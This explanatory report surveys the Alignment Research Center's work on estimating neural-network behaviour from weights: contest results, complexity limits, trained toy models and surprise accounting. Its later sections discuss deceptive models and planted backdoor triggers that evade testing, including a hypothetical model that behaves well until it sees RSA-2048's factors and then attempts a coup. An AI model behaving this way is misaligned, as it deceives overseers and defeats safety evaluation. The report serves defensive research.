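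Several teams kept cumulant propagation but used it to support sampling. Some used it to decide which neurons to sample. A quick calculation gives the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input. If the mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, the neuron is almost always off and the sampler can ignore it. If the mean is equally far above zero, the neuron is almost always on and its output is a linear function of its inputs. These teams then used their samples on the neurons in between. Other teams used propagation as a control variate partway through the network, to correct the sampled average at the end.

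*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic estimator that scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. The team also submitted a second entry designed to optimize the score, which reached 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better, according to the jamesrahenry survey. The second entry ran each network on well-spread points and used propagation through the first nine layers as a control variate, which cut the final error by 17.6%.

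The mechanistic entry still improved on ARC's own method. Cipo, writing for the team, explains that it tracks cumulants up to third order and reconstructs the fourth from a few patterns in the covariances. According to the survey, its error was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order propagation and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order version, while using roughly 1/200 of the fourth-order version's compute.

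The survey covers only what people chose to publish. One participant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all undocumented. Two entries at the top had errors too small for any known technique to explain, and they disappeared from the public ranking when the organisers rescored it. The entry left in first place, whose method was also unpublished, had less than a quarter of the error of the best published entry.

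These gaps could conceal a strong mechanistic method, but AIcrowd's summary of the best entries is consistent with the survey. The prizes may even have biased the published sample towards propagation. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Alignment Research Center offered money for the best ideas, encouraged entrants to write them up, and said it was less interested in methods that relied heavily on sampling.

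### The same contest on wider networks

For Phase 2, AIcrowd used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The larger budget was again enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and the organisers do not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December.

The best public evidence is *Everything we tried*, a September post by the one-person team 504aldo, whose entry was then in about tenth place out of 139. Claude wrote all the code. The entry tracks cumulants up to third order and rebuilds most of the fourth-order information from the covariances at each layer, without running the network on any inputs. It scored about 200 times better than pure sampling while using a quarter of the budget.

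The change from Phase 1 is easiest to see in the raw errors. The figures below are approximate and come from different sets of test networks.

| Method | Mean squared error, 256 wide and 32 deep | Mean squared error, 1,024 wide and 16 deep |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling with the whole budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third-order propagation | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third-order propagation with a rebuilt fourth order | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
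| Best published method based on sampling | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | not known |

Third-order propagation went from about 18 times worse than random sampling to about 27 times better, a roughly 500-fold improvement. This is very close to what the conjecture by Wu and colleagues predicts. The ratio of depth to width fell by a factor of 8, from 1/8 to 1/64, so with K = 3 the relative error should fall by a factor of 8³ = 512. Such close agreement must be partly luck, given how different the implementations were, but it is good evidence that depth relative to width is what matters.

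Part of the Phase 2 entry was fitted to data rather than deduced. Its rule for rebuilding the fourth-order cumulants uses 16 numbers fitted to eight public networks, and 504aldo has no confirmed explanation of why the rule works. Like the learned corrections in the warm-up round, the rule relies on new networks resembling those used for fitting. It halved the error, but the version without it still beat random sampling comfortably.

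The leading Phase 2 entries were somewhat more accurate than 504aldo's and used about 15% of the budget. Their methods are unknown, and 504aldo could only guess at them.

### When combining the two helps

The contest doesn't produce an overall winner between pure deduction and hybrids, but it does show when a hybrid is worth the trouble. Suppose that a calculation has mean squared error a, a sampler has mean squared error b, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average of the two gives the sampler a weight of a/(a + b), and its error is

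ab/(a + b).

Combining the two estimates halves the error if a and b are equal, but barely improves on the better estimate if a is much smaller than b or vice versa.

In Phase 1, the improved propagation method had about eight times the error of sampling at well-spread points. By this formula, adding it to the sampler should reduce the error by about 11%, a modest but useful gain in a contest. A control variate can do better than a simple average, and Team Puffi's 17.6% is in the same range. In Phase 2, the third-order method with a rebuilt fourth order had less than a fiftieth of the error of random sampling. Adding samples from an entire extra budget would improve it by less than 2%. 504aldo also tried control variates and estimated that they would need to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of at least 33 to be worthwhile, but the best achievable factor was 1.5.

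Sampling helps more when the calculation is weaker. The Phase 2 entry in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) weighted an improved second-order calculation at 75% and sampling at 25%. It scored about 25% better than its baseline, but more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's sample-free entry.

A larger budget also favours sampling, because its error keeps falling with more runs, while a propagation method with a fixed K stops improving once it has done its calculation. In Phase 2, random sampling would need about 56 times the budget, or nearly four million runs per network, to match 504aldo's error, and with more runs it would have a lower error. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that raising K improves the estimate at first but eventually makes it diverge. ARC thinks this matters mainly for very narrow networks. For deep networks, its main idea is to use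 more computing on the few directions in which the activations vary most, because the variation becomes concentrated in fewer directions as depth increases. ARC still expected propagation to beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run.

All of these figures concern average activations, which sampling measures well. For rare events, deduction does much better relative to sampling. In the threshold test by Wu and colleagues, at a probability of two in a million, the formula would give random samples a weight of less than 0.1%. But that test used a network with a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64, where propagation already beat sampling on average activations. The contest did not measure rare events, so its results can't show whether deduction would keep its advantage on them at 32 layers and width 256.

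The ratio of depth to width in large language models would not obviously rule out the method. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a ratio of 1/128, although each of its layers does several operations and is more complicated than a layer in these experiments. The larger obstacle is that the error formula assumes random weights, while training can make particular higher-order cumulants large, including ones that the algorithm sets to zero.

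## Whether the method can reach trained networks

Cumulant propagation has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, whereas deployed networks have been trained. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models". Complexity theory and cryptography also give reasons to suspect that no efficient algorithm could produce good estimates for every network.

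### How training breaks the calculation

Setting most of the higher-order cumulants to zero is safe in a wide random network, because each neuron sums many small contributions with unrelated signs, which mostly cancel in the higher-order terms. Training adjusts the weights and can make the signs related, so that the contributions no longer mostly cancel.

Suppose training produces five neurons, each on half the time. Any four are independent, but the number that are on is always even. Every joint cumulant of two, three or four of these neurons is zero, and only the fifth-order cumulant reflects the dependence. A fourth-order method therefore treats all five as independent and gives a probability of 1 in 32 to all of them being on together, which never happens.

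A neuron that detects something rare is harder to handle. Suppose it outputs 1 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise. Measured in units of its standard deviation, its third-order cumulant is about 1,000, its fourth about a million and its fifth about a billion. Because the cumulants grow with order instead of shrinking, stopping at order three or four is least justified for networks with such neurons, which are the ones ARC most wants to catch.

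Training doesn't always make the estimates this much worse. In earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite, Fischer and others trained small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, using a version of the method that tracks only means and covariances. But those models learned from the estimate itself, which may have kept them in the range where it was accurate. ARC's plan also has to work for networks that learned from ordinary data.

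### What complexity theory rules out

Calculating a network's average output exactly is infeasible in general. A ReLU network can imitate any circuit of logic gates, since for inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND and 1 − x computes NOT. If the circuit has n input bits, the network's average output over all 2ⁿ inputs is the fraction that make the circuit return 1. Computing this average exactly would therefore give the number of satisfying inputs, and counting those is one of the hardest problems in a class called #P. Computer scientists believe that it has no efficient algorithm. Even deciding whether the count is zero is as hard as 3SAT.

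ARC needs only an approximation of the average. Wu and colleagues compare the task with a definite integral, which a quickly converging series can approximate well. Random sampling already makes it easy to estimate the average to within a fixed error, however complicated the circuit is.

Estimating a probability to within a fixed margin of error isn't enough for rare failures, because a developer may want to tell a failure probability of 10⁻¹² from zero. For a circuit with 40 input bits, this means deciding whether any of about a trillion inputs satisfies it, and every extra bit doubles the number of inputs.

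A mechanistic estimator can still give a good estimate for a typical problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of which rules out an eighth of all inputs. With 40 variables and 240 randomly chosen conditions, treating the conditions as independent gives a satisfying fraction of (7/8)²⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is far below 1 in 2⁴⁰, the smallest nonzero fraction possible, so the formula probably has no solution, and the estimator can show this without a search. But if somebody built the formula around a solution chosen in advance, the true fraction is at least 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, which is about 75 times the estimate. The estimator would then need an explanation that includes how the formula was built.

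Explanations have limits too. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) is a thesis by Gabriel Wu, Hilton's co-author on the language-model experiments, and is based largely on work at ARC. Wu points out that unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some 3SAT formulas with no solution have no reasonably short proof that they are unsolvable. ARC avoids this problem by letting the estimator trust an explanation it can't check, and by asking for accuracy only on average.

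None of these results refutes the matching sampling principle, which requires only accuracy equal to that of sampling. But ARC wants much greater accuracy for rare failures, and this can't be available for every network if someone has to find the explanation in about the same time as training takes. That accuracy has to come from something special about trained networks.

### Obfuscated weights and the record of training

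Cryptographic methods for scrambling programs create a separate difficulty, because an explanation might exist but be impossible to find in the finished weights. Gabriel Wu considers the hope that whenever someone can efficiently build something surprising, someone can also efficiently find an explanation for it. He thinks this is probably false, and illustrates the problem with ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits.

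Someone could build a circuit with the conjecture's rare property by adding a special rule for inputs that end in zeros. The rule would leave a trace in the circuit's layout, but obfuscation would hide that trace without changing the circuit's behaviour. A program that examined only the finished circuit would probably miss the reason for its behaviour, even though the circuit was easy to build.

ARC's answer is its "train and explain" scheme, which uses a complete record of how the model came about, something an outside codebreaker lacks. The explanation can start out empty, then change a little each time gradient descent, the usual training procedure, slightly adjusts the weights. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the record would include the step that created the secret key.

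This answer works best when someone makes a deliberate change at an identifiable moment. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight slightly at each of many steps, and no single step has to contain anything that looks like a key. Wu suggests that gradient descent may be too local to create a whole backdoor in one step, in which case each step would add only a little new structure to explain. Nobody has shown that these small pieces are easy to explain, or that the explanations combine into one of manageable size.

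Wu also requires less of the explanation, which has to capture only the structure that the model relies on. If training never meaningfully affected some component, the model probably has no strategy that depends on the component's exact behaviour, so a rough guess about that component is enough. This standard is reasonable for a model that is trying to cause harm, because such a model has to represent the harm somehow. It offers less protection against accidents, which Wu expects to be less severe.

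Watching training also requires a developer's cooperation from the beginning. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, asked what would happen if a company was only fine-tuning a base model it had trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Whether explaining costs much more than finding

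Even if explanations exist and the training record contains enough to find them, the search could take too much compute. Christiano's second bet in *Returning to ARC* is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

His main evidence is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour than people could, so perhaps it could also find the explanations, once researchers know how to set up the search.

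Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of the analogy. It states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof came more than 350 years later. By that measure, explaining the pattern took far more work than finding it. But ARC doesn't require proofs, and Wu summarises Terence Tao's much shorter heuristic argument for the theorem.

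Among numbers of about size N, roughly one in N^(1 − 1/n) is a perfect nth power. There are about N^(2/n) pairs of nth powers up to N. If the sum of a pair is no more or less likely than other numbers to be an nth power, then each doubling of N should add about

N^(2/n) × N^(1/n − 1) = N^(3/n − 1)

solutions. For n = 2 this number grows, and there are indeed endlessly many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 4 and above it shrinks quickly enough for the expected total to be finite. For n = 3 it stays constant, so the argument wrongly predicts endless solutions. Correcting it takes deeper facts about elliptic curves.

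A few lines of reasoning therefore explain most of a theorem that took centuries to prove, which supports Christiano's view. The exception also matters, because an estimator that missed structure in a network comparable to elliptic curves would give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Matolcsi adds the Hadamard conjecture as a harder case. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

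The historical record provides even less evidence about how the computation needed for explanation grows, which the bet depends on. If finding something takes T operations and explaining it takes T^1.1, then explaining it takes only about twice as many operations as finding it when T is 1,000, but about 300 times as many for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Christiano accepts this kind of test, and says that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

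Mathematicians also tend to pursue patterns they hope to explain, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. The behaviours that gradient descent finds may be unusually hard to explain, so small trained networks are better evidence than famous theorems.

### A network with one trained layer

In ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, gradient descent trains only the second of two layers of weights, and the first stays random. The network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output, so the second layer is a list v of n₁ numbers. The estimator has to match sampling, on average over the random first layer, for every possible v, including the hardest one that training could produce.

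ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It instead studies the output neuron's value before the final activation function is applied. This value is close to a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of the degree-d terms fill a d-dimensional table with n₀ entries along each side, and every cumulant of the value is an infinite sum of terms built from these tables. If ARC can calculate those sums, it can estimate the network's average output.

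The explanation π supplies the tables. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, π can hold about a million numbers, enough for a full table of degree three (100³ = 1,000,000). ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn the tables while gradient descent trains v. An explanation might thus be a description of the function that the trained weights compute together, in a form that an estimator can use and no human has to read.

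The remaining problem is adding up the infinite sum. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are only large, ARC was still looking in 2025 for efficient ways to calculate the terms and identify those small enough to drop. A complete solution would be real progress because it would cover even weights chosen to be as misleading as possible. It still wouldn't cover deeper networks, in which each trained layer builds on what earlier ones have learned.

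### What counts as full understanding

ARC judges an explanation of a trained network in two ways. One is to compare its estimates with sampling. The other, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the network's behaviour is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that hold by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given those facts.

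ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit with eight inputs that returns TRUE in all 256 possible cases. Without an explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate returns TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

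The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Establishing this takes another 22 yes-or-no observations about the gates. Since either a statement or its negation must be true, no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The circuit passes this test because its designer chose the top half at random and then built the rest to match. For a trained network, nobody can count the bits of optimisation exactly, although the size of the weights sets an upper limit.

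ARC's *AlgZoo* applies both standards to trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The models that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons by the rule

new state = ReLU(W × old state + w × next number).

After the last number, a final set of weights turns the state into a score for each position.

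| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Possible on-off patterns of the neurons | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 16 | Full understanding, and an estimate much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 4,096 | An estimate that roughly matches sampling, and probably full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | about 10⁴⁸ | A partial description, and no competitive estimate |

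For the 10-parameter model, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ vary between wedges of the input plane. The model makes mistakes only in a thin sliver beside the line x₀ = x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, so the estimated error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The checks total about 40 bits of surprise, plausibly as many bits as training had to get right.

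Checking each wedge separately is close to brute force, and the number of possible on-off patterns grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC reduced the work for the 32-parameter model by using approximate symmetries, but had to look for meaningful features instead for the 432-parameter model.

### The 432-parameter model

ARC worked out approximately what five of this model's 16 hidden neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. Others help track what the largest number would be if a particular position were left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

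Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have many more strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the hand-built design. It also had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. So ARC knew roughly what some of the neurons do, but this didn't give it a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

Sampling 10,000 inputs measures the model's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the total is about 29 million, a trivial amount of work for a laptop. ARC has challenged outsiders to match this by deduction, and would consider success on most of its larger models a major research breakthrough. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes adding random noise to the weights and averaging the estimation error over many altered models.

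Christiano wrote in a 2026 comment on *Returning to ARC* that explaining these models "would be a huge milestone for us". Volunteers have since described more of the 432-parameter model, including groups of neurons that track the largest and second-largest numbers so far in the input. Much of this work relies on observing the network as it runs, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the same relationships from the weights.

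One commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have gone further and calculated the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly matching a sampled figure. The code is private, so others can't check the method. The exact match is also a reason for caution, because random sampling would need well over 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places. The tool may only have sorted the errors in one set of samples into categories and added them up again.

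### Looser estimates and stricter proofs

An estimate can be useful for training even when its value is badly wrong. Gabriel Wu tested this on the second-largest task with networks of fewer than 100 parameters. His estimator represents the inputs as a mixture of bell curves. At each neuron, it splits every curve into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off, then keeps only the parts with the largest weights, usually 10,000.

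The estimator consistently underestimated the networks' accuracy by many percentage points. But when Wu adjusted the networks to raise the estimate, their true accuracy usually rose above the level standard training had reached, though a sampling-based objective designed to improve accuracy did better still in most cases. The improvement supports ARC's hope of training models against an estimate, because even an inaccurate estimate helped improve the networks. For rare failures, however, discarding the least probable parts is dangerous, since the failures may be in them.

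A rigorous proof would avoid this risk. In work that ARC supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, and proved lower limits on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the tightest limit but takes the longest proof. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better limits for their length, which is evidence that understanding a network makes it possible to verify it with a shorter proof.

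ARC still judged provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of all the small interactions between a network's parts. If 10,000 interactions can each shift the output by 0.001, a proof may have to allow for a total shift of 10, even though unrelated shifts would typically add up to about 0.1. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same transformer approximated such shifts instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong without warning if the interactions are related.

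### Which facts to explain

Matolcsi's objection about capacity allocation applies mainly to large models, where an explanation can't cover everything. In the plan as he knew it, an algorithm with limited compute would build the explanation piece by piece, guided by a score for its quality. The score would somehow have to give more weight to the pieces that matter for safety.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. A score that rewards deeper explanations would push the algorithm to find that missing theory, gravity. This could take far more compute than training the model did. The algorithm might run out of compute before discovering that the model behaves well only as a way to gain power later. ARC considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector to find the relevant parts of the model, but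 Matolcsi says it had no actual plan for doing so.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer expects to limit the explanation in this way. His version of the estimator with a computing budget needs only one explanation for all typical questions, because the explanation covers everything that training put into the network and the estimator uses its budget to work out the rest.

He also said that ARC had been prepared to treat some purely logical facts as given, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, but now expects to deduce those too.

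This reply removes the need to rank explanations by importance, but Christiano himself says the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. Someone still has to find a complete account of what a trillion-parameter network has learned, and nobody has managed this even for a network with 432 parameters.

The method also depends on which questions count as typical. An algorithm that learns the explanation by improving its answers to typical questions gains little by recording a trigger that affects one question in a billion. Christiano allows extra advice for a very specific question, and this advice can be as long as the question itself. But a question about catastrophes has to specify the catastrophe detector, which may itself be a large model. He also accepts that capacity allocation remains a problem for facts that a model learns from data.

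The new position makes failure easier to recognise. Under the old plan, ARC could excuse an unexplained behaviour as something not worth explaining. Christiano now says ARC would have no such excuse in a purely computational setting such as chess.

### Structure as compression

ARC has only tentative ideas about what a complete account of learned structure would contain. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that resembles the networks they can already handle. For example, a layer with a million weights might consist of random numbers plus a regular pattern that takes only 2,000 numbers to describe.

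ARC's Winer develops a similar idea using the theory of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, while a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, even though they contain no structure worth describing. A related measure called sophistication leaves out the randomness. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For coin flips, this is the set of all strings of the same length, which a tiny program can specify.

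ARC would apply the program to a trained network by describing a family of networks of which that network is a typical member. The estimator could then treat the network as a random draw from that family. Winer describes this as turning a worst-case problem into an average-case one, the kind ARC has had success with. ARC would still need a good estimator for each family, and its existing estimators cover only a few simple kinds of randomness.

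The shortest description of a network may also be too slow to use. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games only by playing against itself, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed specify it completely. But recovering the network from this description means repeating all of its training. Winer suggests giving the estimator a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Watching the training process might be a way to obtain them, although he says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

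Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and blames a lack of well-understood toy examples. He would count that lack as a red flag if it continued. ARC was already concentrating on networks that find the second-largest number in 2024. By 2026 it had analysed the 10-parameter and 32-parameter versions by hand, but it still had no algorithm for producing such explanations automatically.

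## Whether a good estimate would catch a deceptive model

If ARC finds an algorithm that can estimate failure probabilities for large trained models, each estimate would still depend on one catastrophe detector and one distribution of inputs. A deceptive model could fail on inputs the distribution leaves out, or in ways the detector misses, and then even a correct estimate would be falsely reassuring.

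### Learning what users will send

The random networks in ARC's experiments take their inputs from a bell curve, which has a formula. Nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot, so researchers have to learn that distribution from examples. ARC's Winer would let them sample whatever produces the inputs, but never the model. They would start with a family of possible distributions, find the one that best fits real inputs, and then calculate from the weights how the model behaves on that distribution. The family could be as simple as bell curves with an unknown mean, or as rich as everything a certain type of generative model can produce. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this, though he thinks it has recently become a set of well-defined technical questions.

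A developer could use a generative model to produce the requests and treat it as the first part of the network, as the matching sampling principle allows. But an explanation of the joint network would then have to explain the generator too, and a generator trained on real text depends on facts about that text that nobody can deduce.

Winer trusts samples of nature because nothing has optimised nature to fool the tester. Many deployed models now receive inputs that lack this guarantee, because users paste in text that chatbots wrote, search results include AI-written pages, and agents exchange messages with other agents. The most awkward case is the model's own output. By the tenth turn of a conversation, the input includes nine of the model's earlier replies, so anyone who learns the distribution of conversations from logs is learning it partly from the model's own behaviour. If a deceptive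 model behaved well in every logged conversation, the learned distribution would contain only its good behaviour.

ARC could treat only the human turns as nature and calculate the model's turns from its weights. It would then have to do the same for any other AI systems in the conversation. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts this for chess, where predicting which of two programs will win requires an explanation of both. A developer whose chatbot deals with other companies' models usually won't have their weights and would have to use samples instead.

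An adversary can also exploit the difference between the learned distribution and real use. *Where did D go?*, a critique of ARC's plan, describes a planted trigger as something the attacker knows about real use and the defender doesn't. In one example, deployed systems receive sensor readings with four significant figures, but the test platform supplies only three. If a model misbehaves only when the fourth figure is a 7, a distribution learned from the test platform gives every triggering input zero probability, so a perfect estimator would put the probability of misbehavior at zero.

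The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests widening the distribution by adding noise to the training inputs. That would probably work for the sensor but works badly for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 20-token trigger has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ in uniformly random text of that length, and nearly all such text is gibberish. The record of training that ARC plans to use is a better defence, because it should include whatever put the trigger into the weights, even if a sample of the data misses it.

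Random sampling and tail statistics would miss the fourth figure too if they used the same test platform. A red team has an advantage because it can try inputs that the test data never contained.

### A correlation that lies in the world

Even without an adversary, a learned distribution can lack the one fact that matters. Matolcsi imagines an estimator that finds that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, all at once. Suppose that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure probability is

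(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²,

and a billion prompts would be expected to produce 0.008 catastrophes. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the failure probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher and means 200,000 catastrophes.

The missing correlation is a fact about how people write, and the weights might not contain it. ARC holds that nobody can hope to do better. If the model has learned the correlation, a full explanation of the weights should include it, and if it hasn't, the estimator doesn't need information the model lacks. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it means the estimator would help little with ordinary faults, such as the outbursts of Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot in 2023. A model has no particular reason to learn how often users will provoke such outbursts.

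A developer could try to measure the correlation directly by counting how often the three properties coincide in a billion logged prompts. However, the properties that matter will rarely have names like "unkind". They will be patterns of activation inside the model, and checking whether a prompt produces one means running part of the model on it. The developer would then be inferring a correlation between neurons from a sample, which Winer's rule forbids. Winer's division is hard to apply here because a correlation between two neurons depends on both the prompts and the weights.

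Christiano's plan may avoid this problem. ARC would learn facts about the environment with the kind of flexible models machine learning already uses, but train them to predict intermediate quantities in the calculation instead of raw text. This could supply the missing correlation. It's less clear how ARC would stop such a model from also learning the network's behavior by observation.

Sampling handles this problem better than deduction, down to the lowest rate it can measure. When OpenAI replays real conversations, the data already include any correlations between the properties of a prompt, so researchers don't need to know about them. Hybrid estimators do less well because importance sampling requires the true probability of each input, which nobody knows for real traffic.

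### Facts with no further explanation

GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, and nothing inside the model explains the fact further. An estimator has to treat such empirical regularities as given. Matolcsi asks why "the model behaves nicely when asked" shouldn't be one too, since tests can show that a model is nice on many prompts, much as the training text shows that "Obama" follows "Barack". But an estimator that treated niceness as given would never detect a deceptive model. Matolcsi thought ARC was most likely to fail on this problem, and recalled that its researchers often shelved their hardest questions until they could solve it.

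In 2025 an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, in which only facts about data from an unknown source can now count as brute facts and everything purely computational needs an explanation. How a model responds to a given prompt is a computation, so the model's niceness has to be derived.

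Christiano argues that it would be very complicated to assume the conclusion as a fact about the data, by claiming that the model only ever receives prompts on which it is nice. Generating such data would mean drawing a prompt, running the model on it, and drawing again if the model wasn't nice, so describing the data requires describing the whole model. That takes 16 trillion bits for a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, whereas picking out two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits. An estimator that favors simpler facts about data would therefore accept the "Obama" fact and reject the claim about nice prompts. ARC wants a large collection of these simple facts, from which it can calculate the model's performance.

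Some data, such as a table of random values, have no simple description, so a model can only memorise them. Christiano doesn't think deception could be hidden in memorised data like this, because a misaligned model needs internal mechanisms for planning, memory and inference, and how those mechanisms behave is a computational fact.

This answers the question well in principle, but ARC has not tested it and doesn't plan to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Real data may also blur the distinction. If the training text includes millions of polite transcripts from earlier chatbots, then "AI assistants are polite" is a simple, true statement about that text. The estimator could use it to predict the text, but would still have to derive this model's politeness from the model's weights. A practical algorithm might not keep these two tasks separate.

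Rival methods such as random sampling and tail statistics don't have this difficulty, because they treat good behaviour as a regularity without explaining it. If ARC can't distinguish explaining that regularity from assuming it, its estimator loses its main advantage over them.

### A trigger that no distribution contains

The hardest case for ARC is Christiano's example of a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then attempts a coup. Nobody can trick it with false factors, because it can check them with a single multiplication.

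Suppose the testers choose the most favourable distribution they can sample from, in which every input is a message that offers a random prime of the right length as a factor. There are about 10³⁰⁵ such primes and only two are correct, so the failure probability is roughly 10⁻³⁰⁵. A perfect estimator would return that value. Any ordinary fault would be far more common, so the testers could not tell from the estimate that the model was deceptive.

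It would be no more useful for training. Write a for the chance that the trigger appears, s for the chance that the model defects when it does, and b for the chance of failure from every other cause. Because the trigger is so rare, the failure probability is very nearly

p = as + b.

Training would need to lower s from 1 to 0, but that would reduce p by only 10⁻³⁰⁵. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the improvement would round to zero. Training on the logarithm of p, which magnifies small differences, would help only if b were also almost zero. With b at 10⁻¹², the slope of log p with respect to s is still only about 10⁻²⁹³.

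Somebody may eventually factor RSA-2048. The public factoring record rose from 829 bits, set in 2020, to 896 bits in September 2026. RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number, according to the usual formula for the best known method. But a deceptive model could wait for a better method or a large quantum computer.

ARC acknowledges this problem and answers that the attacker must be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, "the two primes whose product is RSA-2048" specifies an input exactly, even though no one can write it down. An estimator working from this description might deduce that the model's multiplication check will succeed, whatever the primes are, and that the model will then attempt a coup. The failure probability on this distribution is close to 1, so training would have a strong signal.

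*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes an earlier version of this idea, in which the attacker proposes "pseudo-inputs", or descriptions of inputs. Christiano required that a model be able to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input without much difficulty, and that the attacker be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists. The attacker may propose "an input that contains X", but not a description that picks out whichever inputs would turn the agent murderous, because every model would fail on that by definition.

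ARC's formal work doesn't yet cover this case. The matching sampling principle assumes uniformly random inputs, and *Where did D go?* objects that this leaves out the attacker's distribution. For most distributions the objection fails, because the principle has to hold for every network, including one that begins with a generator turning random inputs into the attacker's distribution. But a generator can produce only inputs that somebody can compute, so the principle doesn't cover the RSA-2048 distribution. As of 2025, Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

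Someone would also have to think of RSA-2048. The model's trigger might instead be a different puzzle, or a future that it predicts from what ARC calls "arcane sociological principles". ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if an attacker can choose the trigger freely, a defender can't in general do better than chance. The attacker can take two functions that agree on nearly every input and choose as the trigger an input on which they differ, and the defender can't tell which function is the bad one. ARC's formal results therefore assume a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model should be easier to distinguish, because its internal reasoning differs from a benign model's, but ARC says this difference is hard to formalise.

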